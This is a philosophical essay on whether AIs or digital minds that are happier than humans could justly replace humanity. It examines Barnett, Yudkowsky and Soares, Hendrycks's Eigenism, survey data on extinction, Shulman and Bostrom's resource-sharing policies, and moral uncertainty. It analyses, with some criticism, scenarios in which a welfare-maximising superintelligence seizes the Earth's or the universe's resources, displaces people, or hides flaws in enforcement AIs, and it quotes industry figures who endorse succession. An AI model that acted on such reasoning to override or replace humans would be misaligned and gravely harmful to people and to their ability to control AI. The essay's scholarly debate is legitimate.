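Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, considers AIs that do not share human preferences, rather than a machine that sets out to create happy minds. He argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer a future under human control to one under AI control. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation, but AIs that displaced us would probably build their own. Work to align AI with human preferences might therefore be roughly neutral from a total utilitarian's point of view.

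The case for letting happier AIs replace humans depends on whether the AIs would be conscious and whether they would create other conscious minds. Barnett thinks consciousness may arise naturally in sufficiently complex minds. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. An AI with a pointless goal could still enjoy achieving it. A person's desire for a luxury watch does not seem much nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but satisfying either might produce pleasure.

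Barnett also does not expect humans to do much for total welfare. Few people are total utilitarians, and most prefer to preserve nature rather than turn it into something happier. When people create other conscious beings, it is often for their own purposes, as with farm animals. He expects a human-controlled civilisation to spend most of its resources on its own consumption. Economic efficiency would then largely determine whether its AIs were conscious, much as it would if AIs were in control. AIs trained on human writing might also acquire some human moral ideas.

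Barnett quotes a less optimistic view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks people are too quick to compare AIs with children. Christiano says it would be just as accurate to compare them with corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise its profits. Barnett replies that even such an AI could be conscious.

A total utilitarian could still object that welfare produced by accident may be insignificant compared with welfare produced on purpose. Suppose a civilisation devotes 1% of its resources to creating the happiest minds it can, and resources used this way yield 1,000 times as much welfare as they would elsewhere. That 1% would produce about ten times as much welfare as the other 99%. The choice between a human future and an AI one would then depend mainly on which was more likely to have members who cared about creating happy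 minds. We know that some humans do. Barnett thinks AIs might care as much or more, but nobody knows what such AIs would value.

Barnett thinks human extinction would be terrible, mainly because everyone alive would die. He is less concerned about preserving the species for its own sake. He notes that someone who cared enough about that might delay a cure for ageing by a century to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die early as a result.

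Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the more general idea that it might be best for more advanced minds to replace us. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they care about all minds that can flourish, however strange, and hope that humanity will one day share the universe with many kinds. They expect a superintelligence built under present conditions to prevent this. It might not be sentient, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with happy minds. It might also destroy other civilisations as it spread. *Losing the Future* describes a future in which machines harvest the energy of every star for thousands of light years, with nobody there to enjoy it.

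Soares illustrates the danger with a story about an AI that kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets satisfy odd drives that the AI acquired in training, and no two speak the same words, but no conscious being exists to watch them. The story shows how a complex future could have no value, but it is not evidence that this will happen. Barnett's point that AIs are trained on human writing is a reason to expect something less alien, although he accepts that an AI could understand human concepts without sharing human preferences.

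Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity should stop trying to build superintelligence until people understand far more about how to do it well. They expect stopping to improve the prospects of both humans and other minds, so they do not think it sacrifices other minds for the sake of people. Their reply is strongest against building a superintelligence now and hoping that its successors will be happy. It does not address whether someone who already has a machine that can reliably create happy minds may let it use the Earth to do so.

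## Why humans would resist, and whether their reasons are good

If a superintelligence began to clear farmland for data centres, people would fight it, and few would ask whether the new minds were happier than humans. Natural selection favoured ancestors who clung to life and defended their children, and we have inherited their urges. This does not tell us whether resistance would be right, because evolved motives, such as parents' love for their children, can still be good ones to act on.

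Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether the theory or the intuition is at fault when utilitarianism conflicts with what people feel is right. Here the answer depends on what reasons the resisters could give. Someone might resist to stay alive, out of loyalty to humanity, or because nobody had asked her, and these reasons do not all justify the same things.

### Staying alive and protecting a family

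A woman who resists the superintelligence could say that she wants to live and wants her daughter to live. On most moral views, she needs no further reason. The prerogatives that Greaves describes let people give extra weight to their own lives, and she takes nothing from the new minds by resisting, since they do not exist yet.

Some utilitarians are uneasy about the mother's preference for her daughter. AI Frontiers notes that the philosopher Peter Singer has praised the physician Paul Farmer, who saw it as a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other people's children. Other utilitarians defend family love for its results, since children do better when somebody cares about them in particular. That defence fails here, because digital minds might flourish without parents, and the mother's love would then prevent far more welfare than it produced. She has to claim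 that she may protect her child even when the world would be better if she did not. Most people believe this within limits. They would let her save her daughter rather than two strangers, but many would hesitate if a million people would die as a result.

Her reason supports protecting people who are alive, and perhaps the grandchildren they hope for. It gives her no grounds to object if people gradually and willingly stop having biological children, as Shiller proposes.

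### Humanity's future and the value of what exists

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many people would lose interest in curing cancer or making bridges safer in earthquakes. Part of their distress would be for the children and friends the asteroid would kill, so he also considers a case in which nobody dies early but people can no longer have children. He expects a similar loss of interest there, and concludes that much of what we do matters to us only because we assume others will live after us. If he is right, the last generations of humans would lose something important even if they all died of old age.

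Artificial descendants could make up for part of this loss. A mathematician could leave them an unsolved problem, and a novelist could hope they would read her books. The cancer researcher's work would be no use to them, because they would have no cells. The last humans would lose less if they could see the new minds as heirs rather than strangers. A machine that maximised welfare would have no reason to give the new minds an interest in unfinished human projects unless that made them happier.

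The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that if a thing is valuable, we have a reason to keep that very thing, even when destroying it would make room for something somewhat better. A town that pulled down its medieval church to build a finer one would have failed to value the church it had. Similarly, people would not exchange a friend for a stranger who was slightly better company. On this view, the prospect of better successors does not by itself cancel humanity's claim to continue.

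Cohen defended a bias in favour of existing value, which a large enough gain could override. Replacement is supposed to bring an enormous gain. His view also concerns the loss of valuable things, so the few small communities that Shiller would allow might satisfy it.

### Loyalty to our own kind

Some advocates of AI regard attachment to humanity as a prejudice. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google cofounder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". The term "speciesist" likens favouring one's own species to favouring one's own race. If a chip could feel the same pain as a brain, caring less about the chip's pain because of what the chip is made of would seem to be the same kind of mistake as racism.

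Bernard Williams replied to the general charge in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought that nothing is important to the universe, so there is no cosmic scale on which we could be rating ourselves too highly. Humans are important to us, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He thought a human who considered helping them on principle would have to ask which side she was on.

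People have also asked "Which side are you on?" on behalf of nations and races. A white Southerner who helped slaves escape had to answer it, and he was right not to side with his own race. Williams thought the comparison with racism fails because people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, whereas racists have usually felt the need to invent further claims about the people they oppressed. But being comfortable giving a reason doesn't make it a good one.

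Someone can oppose replacement without holding the view that Page attacks. A person who works to save gorillas from extinction does not have to think that a gorilla's toothache is worse than a chimpanzee's. Similarly, someone can want humanity to continue and still count a digital mind's pain as equal to her own. This kind of loyalty is a reason not to create our replacements, but a much poorer reason to mistreat digital minds that already exist, just as a father may pay for his daughter's music lessons but may not steal from another child to do it.

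Loyalty may also extend beyond biology. According to Torres, most people who share Silicon Valley's dominant outlook think posthumans should take over from our species, but want them to be transformed versions of us, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Many of them reject handing the world to a separate line of AIs. Someone loyal to humanity would have to decide whether these transformed descendants were still part of it.

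### A test for status quo bias

Preferring the world as it is may be only a habit. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for this. If people think it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to decrease it, they should explain why the present amount is best. For example, someone who opposes making people cleverer would presumably oppose making them less clever too, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if human intelligence were already exactly right.

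The test does not fit replacement neatly, because if no digital minds are sentient yet, they use none of the Earth's resources and nobody can consider giving them less. We can instead reverse the history and suppose that trillions of happy digital minds already lived here, and someone proposed deleting them to make room for eight billion humans. Most people would presumably be appalled. If we would protect whichever population got here first, our objection to replacing humans may have little to do with their being human.

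Cohen could accept this result. On his view, those who exist have a claim that possible newcomers lack, so it would be wrong to delete the digital minds or to replace us. This explains why the present position is special in both cases, as the test requires. A person moved only by loyalty, by contrast, would side with a few surviving humans on Mars who wanted the Earth back, against trillions of happy minds. Anyone who finds that monstrous probably has some other reason for resisting replacement.

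### Doubts about the new minds

People might resist because they suspected that the new minds felt nothing, or that they suffered. Either suspicion would be a good reason to stop a machine built in the near future. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* adds that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals its training happened to give it unless its makers had learned how to give it the goals they intended. Wanting a world of flourishing AIs is therefore not a reason to build a superintelligence before its makers can do that. Another commenter replies that such a machine might still be good at maximising its own wellbeing, which is possible but would be a matter of luck.

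A machine that maximised expected welfare might replace humans with digital minds even if it doubted that those minds were sentient. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, digital minds get 120 times as much welfare as humans from the same energy. If the minds were certain to be happy if sentient, the machine would favour them whenever the chance that they were sentient was above 1 in 120. At a chance of 2%, it would replace us despite being 98% confident that this would leave no sentient beings in the universe. A person could accept the total view's ranking of outcomes and still refuse that gamble, by giving the worst outcome more weight than its probability alone would justify.

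If a reliable test showed that the minds were sentient and happy, people who had resisted only because they doubted this would no longer have a reason to resist. Most people would probably resist anyway, which suggests that doubt is not their main motive, though it may be their best argument at present.

### Who gets to decide

Even someone who thought replacement would be good might object to a few engineers bringing it about. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a machine to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence existed. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and regard this as the natural next step in evolution (openparliament.ca). *Would the Singularity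 Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that if he were not involved, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him.

A defender of replacement could answer that majorities have often been wrong about whose interests count, and that societies adopted the steam engine without a referendum. But people who disliked the steam engine could keep arguing about it and could regulate it when it killed workers, whereas nobody could correct a mistaken decision to end humanity.

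This objection concerns how the decision is made, so it would disappear if people freely chose to give way to their successors. It also counts against some ways of keeping humans in charge, because a generation that made human control permanent would be deciding for everyone who came later, human or digital. Utilitarians who worry about this call it "lock-in".

### What surveys show about extinction

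Surveys can show something about why people would resist, though not whether they would be right to. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans about human extinction, and 78% said it would be bad. They then tested whether people care more about the deaths or the lost future, using a comparison that Parfit devised.

Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Someone who cares mainly about the victims should think the first 80% of deaths make more difference than the last 20%, while someone who cares mainly about the future should think the opposite, because survivors can rebuild. The table shows the percentage who thought the last 20% made more difference, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. The samples included 1,251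 Britons, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
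| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without prompting, most people objected mainly to the deaths. This fits the idea that our resistance comes more from the wish to live and protect others than from attachment to humanity's future. But many people gave a different answer once they thought about the future, so Scheffler's concern is not limited to philosophers. The version about infertility, which comes closest to a peaceful end for humanity, roughly doubled the percentage in Britain, while the smaller rise in the United States was not statistically significant.

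A more recent study found less agreement that extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans died out within a century.

| Sample | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 people in the United States, 2022 | 68.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
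| 143 people in China, 2023 | 69.9% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| 251 people in the United States, 2024 | 66.1% | 6.8% | 27.1% |

The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. On average, they thought extinction without suffering was less bad, but still bad. In the first US sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, but when the second sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

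*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on what people think makes one human population better than another. The results are evidence against the claim that ordinary people reject premise 1. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, so they did not share Narveson's neutrality. In the earlier study by Schubert and his colleagues, however, Americans gave an average answer of only 4.45 on a seven-point scale, barely above the midpoint, when asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, so support for creating happy people may depend on how researchers ask about it.

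Participants also preferred populations with higher total welfare and populations with higher average welfare. Caviola and colleagues report that participants even favoured adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised its average welfare, as the average view implies for Parfit's hell. When prompted to reflect, participants preferred the higher total more strongly. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes an experiment in which people, on average, wanted roughly 100 happy lives for every unhappy one before they would create a new world. A superintelligence that produced one miserable mind for every million happy ones would easily meet that standard.

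The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed a total of 3,500 Americans about digital minds in 2021 and 2023. It found that 71% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them, but 69% supported a ban on creating them. Many people apparently think that digital minds would matter morally but would still rather not have any. These views are consistent if existing minds have moral claims that possible minds lack.

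These results don't settle what people would think of happy successors. Schubert and his colleagues told participants in the wonderful-future version that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Digital minds might preserve both. Coleman and his colleagues mentioned AI as a possible cause of extinction but did not ask about AIs living on afterwards, and most of their participants imagined a catastrophe full of suffering. Someone who thinks such an extinction would be bad might object less, or just as much, to a gentle end in which conscious beings inherited human culture.

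### The dispute over utilitarians in AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) that people with utilitarian sympathies hold influential posts in AI companies and may one day have to choose between securing human survival and keeping open the chance of an enormous amount of AI welfare. He allows that perhaps none of them wants humans to die out, but he worries that some would accept the risk. He calls their influence an "insider threat" and thinks the US government should eventually block it.

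Much of the essay's evidence is personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and the founders of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. These ties make it likely that the leaders know the arguments for replacement, but don't show that they would act on them. The essay's remarks about the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran until it closed, are stronger evidence. The institute sometimes distinguished risks to intelligent life that began on Earth from risks to humans in particular. If humans died out but happy AIs survived, the first kind of disaster would hardly have happened.

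Hendrycks distinguishes utilitarians from accelerationists, who want to increase intelligence, complexity and energy use, and who see more intelligent machines as our natural heirs. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be our moral superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. The essay cites no survey to support these estimates, and they would be hard to check because people may hide such views. An employee of Elon Musk's company xAI posted accelerationist opinions online and shortly afterwards announced that he no longer worked there.

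Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, is one of the best-known successionists. Jacobin reports that he said publicly in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The essay in AI Frontiers classes him as an accelerationist, but it also quotes him as saying that extinction would be acceptable if we were really holding the universe back from being as good as it could be. A utilitarian could make the same claim about value.

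In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing Page argue to Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step. Page does not seem to have published a defence of this view himself. Musk, who took humanity's side in that argument, is now accused of holding a similar view. On 5 October 2026, Torres reports, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, though the post did not say what should happen to humans afterwards.

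Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how fair Hendrycks's essay was. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* recommended it as well informed. A commenter objected that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned about human extinction, and that a utilitarian who doubts that AIs will have good lives can want humans to stay in control. The commenter also complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners would also have disliked the conclusion that they should free their slaves, which follows from impartial concern for welfare.

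This is a fair criticism of his method, but freeing the slaves ended a wrong to people who already existed, whereas replacement would harm people who exist for the sake of others who do not. Hendrycks's remedy has a problem too, because a government that blocked utilitarian influence in AI companies would be deciding which moral beliefs may guide their work, although it would at least have to answer to voters.

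### Weighting welfare by connection

The essay recommends an alternative to utilitarianism, which Hendrycks had set out in *Eigenism*. An agent with a given identity should maximise

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …,

where w is each being's wellbeing and c is its connectedness, the share of the agent's identity that it carries. Identity here means a pattern of information, such as memories, values and relationships. If c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everybody else, the formula gives egoism. If c is the same for everybody, it gives utilitarianism. Hendrycks wants something in between.

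To measure connectedness, he divides the credit for each piece of information among all who carry it. If only you and your sister remember a childhood holiday, you each get half the credit for that memory. If a billion people speak your language, each gets almost no credit for it. In his illustrative figures for one person, the self has 0.577 of the total connectedness, a spouse 0.093, an only child 0.085 and a close AI companion 0.070, provided the companion is sentient. A stranger in another country has less than a trillionth.

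A community can have an identity too, and its officials should protect it. Suppose the members of a human community have a welfare of 100 each, and a tenth of its identity is generic information that digital minds could carry equally well. If a vast population of digital minds arrived, they would take nearly all the credit for that tenth. With a welfare of 1 each, they would lower the community's score from 100 to

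0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1.

Adding more of them would make almost no difference, because they would only split the same credit into smaller shares. Eigenism therefore removes the advantage of large numbers, which the case for replacement mostly relies on.

It does not remove the advantage of greater happiness. If each digital mind had a welfare of 10,000, their arrival would raise the score to 90 + 1,000 = 1,090. Replacing the humans entirely would give 1,000, which is ten times the original score but less than the 1,090 from keeping them. On these invented figures, an eigenist should welcome the new minds and let the humans stay, unless the humans' resources could raise the welfare of every digital mind above 10,900. Hendrycks could reply that unfamiliar minds would carry far less than a tenth of our identity, though AIs that learned from human writing might carry much of it.

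### Objections to Eigenism

The essay in AI Frontiers criticises Matthew Adelstein for wanting to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Adelstein attacked Eigenism in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He denies that similarity has any moral importance. If two strangers differ only in that one shares your favourite colour, Eigenism gives you slightly more reason to care about that one. He also thinks the theory misdescribes love, because a man should help his wife for her own sake, not because she carries part of his identity.

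Hendrycks has a partial reply. He says that connectedness need not be a matter of identity, so someone who accepts his view could weigh relationships directly and drop the idea that caring for others extends self-interest. He also gives most weight to rare information such as shared memories, so a shared favourite colour would count for almost nothing, though Adelstein would say it should count for nothing.

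The rule for sharing credit has a more serious problem. Suppose Bob is being tortured, and someone makes a million exact copies of him in the same torment. Under the rule, the copies share the weight that Bob had alone, so, as Adelstein points out, making them would not be bad. Hendrycks says the rule belongs to one version of Eigenism and that the theory can do without it. Without it, though, every new mind would add its own weight, and enough barely happy AIs could again outweigh a flourishing human community.

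Adelstein finds the weights absurd. By the figures in Hendrycks's paper, a person's own welfare counts over 900 billion times as much as a foreign stranger's, though Adelstein puts it at 360 billion. He infers that enjoying one meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* noticed that the family dog gets about three-quarters as much weight as all foreign strangers combined, and worried that the theory could also justify favouring one's own sex or race. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative, and argues that shared race adds a negligible amount and that people have separate reasons not to harm strangers, such as the disapproval of others. Better estimates might lower the dog's weight, but they would be unlikely to make strangers count for much, because the theory gives weight to what people share with the agent, and most strangers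 share very little that is rare.

A superintelligence that followed Eigenism would apply the same formula from its own point of view. Hendrycks warns that a system with thin, interchangeable relationships with hundreds of millions of users would have almost no connection to any of them, and would lose nothing of itself by destroying any one user. He wants companies to build AIs that share a long, private history with particular people, so that protecting those people becomes part of the AI's own interest. People without such an AI would have to hope that someone else's AI cared about them.

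## Dividing resources and choosing a goal when ethics is uncertain

People who disagree about which population is best may still agree on how to share the universe, because humans could live extremely well on a tiny part of the resources a superintelligence could reach. Such a bargain requires much less agreement than Hong's theory, which also leads to a division, but only for people who accept the theory.

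### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- A: humans get all the resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it may be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, 0.01% of them is a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive today, and having 10,000 times as many would hardly improve anyone's life.

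The 90% figure is a guess, and it applies to people who mainly want good lives for themselves and their families. Someone who wants humanity to direct the course of history would like C much less. The policy also depends on settling space, because 0.01% of Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, which could not feed eight billion people.

A deal is easier, however, because most people care far more about the Earth and the next few generations than about distant galaxies and the distant future. Bostrom and Shulman point out that on the total view it does not matter where or when good lives happen, so that view's share could lie mostly in those distant places and times. They also propose several minimum shares for humans, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before: everyone should have access to a fantastically good life, everyone should have a quadrillionth of the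 accessible resources, and humanity as a whole should control perhaps a tenth. If probes could reach 10²⁰ stars, a quadrillionth would be 100,000 stars per person, yet eight billion such shares would be less than 0.001% of the total.

Both sides have a reason to accept C before they know who will prevail. Suppose A and B are equally likely. An ordinary person would value that gamble about half as much as A, and C 90% as much as A. A supporter of the total view would value the gamble at little more than half of B, and C at nearly all of B. That supporter should refuse C only if B is almost certain to happen anyway.

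### Why a strict maximiser would refuse

A superintelligence that had already prevailed would not need to bargain, and if it maximised total welfare, it would take even the last 0.01% of resources. If all the resources could support 10³⁸ lives, that share could support 10³⁴, which is more than a trillion trillion times the present human population.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a similar case, in which the best thing to do is turn the accessible universe into whatever material produces the most pleasure. He suggests setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years, leaving about a hundred billion other galaxies available for pleasure. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this arrangement even if morality did not permit it, so he gives morality great weight but not absolute priority.

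He also distinguishes two instructions people might give a machine. One is to do whatever is morally best. The other is to do what humanity would want, as long as it is morally permissible. If people have the prerogatives that Greaves describes, keeping a galaxy is permissible even though giving it up would be better, and a machine with the second instruction would let them keep it. But if strict utilitarianism is true, the best act is the only permissible one, and a machine that discovers this would take everything under either instruction. People who want to keep a galaxy whatever turns out to be true about ethics would have to make that part of the machine's goal.

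### Protecting a minority

Even a machine willing to share resources with humans would have to keep doing so as other minds outnumbered and outproduced them. Suppose a government pays each of eight billion people 1,000 units a year, and then eight trillion digital minds also qualify. The same budget now pays everyone about 1 unit, which might keep a digital mind running but let a human starve. Paying whoever would benefit most would be even worse for humans, since the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. Humans would also have only about 0.1% of the votes in an election where each mind had one vote.

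Limits on reproduction could prevent this. To test whether such limits would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Governments would probably ration permits, or require parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves, the law might make them share a single vote with their copies. Rules that we would accept for humans in these circumstances do not seem discriminatory when applied to digital minds. This is a good argument for restricting future copying, but a weaker one for denying an equal vote to eight trillion minds that already exist and did not choose their number.

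The speed of digital life adds to the danger. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and seizures of property remained as common as they have been in history, but on a digital timescale, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. A society running a thousand times faster than ours would go through 80,000 years of politics in one human lifetime. They suggest "treaty bots", AIs that would permanently enforce an agreement, such as one protecting a minority. If both sides built the bot together, the more capable side could hide a flaw in it. That risk would be smaller if the less capable side built it and the other side only inspected it, but humans might not be able to build anything strong enough to restrain a superintelligence.

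Designers could instead make most digital minds want to uphold humanity's share and pass that wish on to the minds they create. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would be wrong, since many people would object to parents who engineered a child's genes so that she would respect the existing order. They see two differences between the cases. A child has a natural starting point that her parents could leave alone, whereas programmers must give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the ones her parents chose, while a digital mind could be free of such conflicts.

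These replies would also excuse designing contented slaves, so they are not enough by themselves. Bostrom and Shulman accept that consent does not always protect a mind, especially when somebody has engineered the consent, and they oppose creating minds that are likely to be miserable even if those minds would approve of their own creation. Policy C is easier to defend because a happy mind that willingly leaves humans only one part in ten thousand gives up nothing it needs.

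### A small chance that the total view is true

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, rather than about the facts. Someone could know exactly how many happy minds a galaxy would support and still be unsure whether creating them would be good.

One way to decide is to treat moral uncertainty like any other risk and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a machine gives 1% credence to the total view, which rates full conversion of the universe at +1,000,000, and 99% to views that rate it at −1,000. All of them rate leaving things alone at 0. The expected value of conversion is

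0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = +9,010.

So the machine converts the universe even though it is 99% sure that this makes things worse. With these ratings, it would do the same at any credence in the total view above about 0.1%.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend this approach where such comparisons are possible. A cyclist reasons similarly when she locks her bicycle even though the chance of theft that day is below 5%. The main alternative, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, object that if the most likely of many theories has only a 10% chance of being true, this rule could select an option that is 90% likely to be much worse than another. The rule also depends on how we count theories. If we split the total view into several versions,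 each with its own account of welfare, another theory may become the favourite, even though we are as confident as before that some version of the total view is true.

Greaves and Ord show that the expected-value approach tends to favour the total view when populations are large. Adding a person with wellbeing of 50 to nine people at 100 lowers the average by 5, but adding the same person to a billion people at 100 lowers it by only 0.00000005. On the total view, the addition is worth 50 in both cases. In a large enough population, the total view therefore determines the answer, however unlikely it is to be true. People attracted to variable-value views often have the opposite intuition, that numbers matter most when there are few people.

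They also estimate how large the effect might be. In one example, humanity settles 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet has a tenth of the Earth's population, with half the quality of life, and the project lowers the quality of life of people on Earth by 10% for a century. The gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view. Someone would therefore favour settlement unless her credence in the total view were below about one in 100 million.

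The view that prevails could be another critical-level view instead of the total view, since credences in several critical levels act like a single credence in their weighted average. If a machine gives 40% credence to the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and 10% to a critical level of 20, the effect is the same as giving 50% credence to a level of 4. If the average level were high enough, creating a large population with mediocre lives would count as a large loss instead of a gain.

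Expected value can also favour sharing. In the universe example, suppose policy C fully satisfies the other views, so its value on them is 0 instead of −1,000. On the total view, C is worth 999,900, which is 100 less than full conversion. By choosing C over full conversion, a machine with 1% credence in the total view would lose 1 unit of expected value on that view and gain 990 on the others. It would prefer C as long as its credence in the total view was below about 91%.

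This depends on the invented ratings. The sunlight that falls on the Earth could support 17 million billion digital minds. If a digital life and a human life have equal value, a 1% chance that those lives matter is worth 170 trillion lives, compared with the eight billion people who would be lost. The machine would take the Earth unless a human death had as much weight under the other views as more than 20,000 new lives have under the total view.

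### Putting moral theories on one scale

The calculation assumes that a unit of value on one theory is worth the same as a unit on another. Greaves and Ord give an example in which the choice depends on this assumption. Population A has four people at welfare level 50, and B has sixteen at 25. A is better by 25 on the average view and B is better by 200 on the total view, so someone with equal credence in both seems to have a reason to choose B. But if we multiply every value on the average view by a million, its rankings stay the same and the choice switches to A.

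Two theories sometimes agree on enough to put their values on a common scale. For example, the total view and a person-affecting view can agree about how good it is to cure somebody who already exists, and disagree only about whether new people count. Greaves and Ord use that comparison in the settlement example.

Another solution is to give every theory the same range between its best and worst outcomes. If each theory's range in the example is 1 unit, full conversion has an expected value of 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, and the machine leaves the universe alone. But it is unclear which outcomes to include. Counting only the options available now gives a theory on which the choice hardly matters as much influence as one on which it matters enormously. If we count every possible outcome, there may be no best one, since on the total view a larger happy population is always better. Equalising the variance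 of each theory's values avoids the need for a best outcome, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) devotes a chapter to voting on this basis. But the variance depends on how much weight each possible outcome gets, and Greaves and Ord find that the total view can still prevail in some versions of this method.

A moral parliament avoids the need for a common scale. Bostrom described the idea in 2009 and credited it partly to Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. In the example, a simple vote would defeat full conversion by 99 to 1. The total view's single delegate could still offer support on other questions in return for some distant galaxies that nobody else wanted, and the result might resemble policy C. However, nobody has settled the rules of bargaining. Under plain majority rule, delegates with 51% of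 the seats could ignore the rest, while a rule that protects minorities may also reward delegates who threaten to do what others consider terrible.

Defenders of maximising expected value can reply that all these methods sometimes ignore a real chance of an enormous loss. But their own method gives great influence to theories that almost nobody believes. If the machine also had a one-in-a-million credence in a theory that rated conversion at −1,000,000,000,000, the expected value would fall by a million and the total view would be outweighed. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would abandon the method because of such results.

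### What people, or all sentient beings, would want

Designers could tell a machine to work out what people would want after much more thought, instead of choosing among ethical theories themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine would model each person's mind and, without altering the person, estimate how their wishes would change with more knowledge and better reasoning. It would then act on the wishes that people would come to share.

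This avoids permanently fixing today's opinions, but somebody still has to decide whose wishes the machine should extrapolate. Yudkowsky's proposal includes only living humans. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares this with extrapolating only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive of an AI company. Those people might come to care about everyone else, but few of us would want to rely on it. Moret argues that relying on humans is even riskier for animals and digital minds, given how humans treat farm animals, and that leaving them out increases the risk of astronomical suffering. He therefore proposes including every sentient being.

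The rule for including minds that do not exist yet matters greatly. If the machine had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes and ignore everyone else. Under Moret's rule, it acts at each moment on the extrapolated wishes of those who already exist. Those existing minds would know that any new minds would later have a say, so they could decline to create minds that would outvote them.

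This gives existing beings some protection against replacement, but humans would be a small minority of them. There are perhaps 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person. Even if an ant's wishes counted only a millionth as much as a person's, ants as a group would outweigh us. It is also hard to say what an ant would want if it could reason about ethics, or whether a mind that could do so would still be an ant's.

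A political objection is that most people would probably vote against giving animals and machines equal consideration, so a company that did it anyway would override them. Moret replies that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to be represented, and that earlier majorities would have excluded many humans. This is a good reason to think the majority would be mistaken, but it does not show that a few programmers may overrule them, particularly when a mistake could be permanent.

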